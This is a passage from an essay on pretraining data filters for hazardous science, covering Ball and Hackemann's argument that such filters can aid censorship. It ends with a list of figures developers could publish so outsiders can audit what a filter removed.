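A filter that removes text about nerve agents can remove text about a massacre if someone changes the word list or the classifier's training examples. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI safety researchers are unintentionally improving censorship tools. They define misuse fairly narrowly, as controlling information in ways that violate recognised human rights or serve a few powerful actors at the expense of everyone else.

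Some of this is already happening. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies begin by removing "problematic" information from their training data and compiling lists of sensitive keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's official newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training models. Censorship of public text can also affect developers who don't want to censor. Studies that Ball and Hackemann cite found that Western models avoid some subjects when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in that script has passed through censors.

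Pretraining filters are harder to misuse than other methods in one respect, because they require control of the whole training process and a lot of computing. But Ball and Hackemann rate their effect as the deepest. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that the model is withholding something. A model trained without text about an event may give a vague or wrong answer, and the user can't tell whether information was deliberately removed or the model just doesn't have it.

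How much this objection matters depends on how much safety research adds to what censors can already do. Governments removed unwelcome text with keyword lists long before anyone filtered for bioweapons, and a state that controls its AI companies can demand filtering without a published paper. Better classifiers do help censors, because they can find viewpoints that keyword lists would miss. But people can work around the filtering by giving a censored model the missing history in a prompt, or by retraining it if its weights are public.

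Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, but they call for competition between models, better auditing, public education and for researchers to think more about misuse. Their objection gives developers who filter hazardous science a good reason to keep the target narrow and let outsiders check what the filter removed. Publishing every removed document would defeat the purpose of filtering, but an independent auditor could inspect a random sample to confirm that it contains virology and not political criticism.

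### Figures to publish

Outsiders could check most of the calculation above if developers published these figures:

- the subjects the filter targeted, and the share of documents and tokens it removed from each part of the corpus
- its precision and recall on a random sample of the real corpus
- scores in target, adjacent and unrelated subjects for matched filtered and unfiltered models, with the smallest loss each test could detect
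- the rise in prediction loss on general text, and the extra compute needed to offset it
- each adjacent field's share of use, and the rate of needless refusals in that field
- the tokens and compute needed to restore the removed ability, and the model's scores when the prompt contains the missing information
- the cost of the filter and the trial runs
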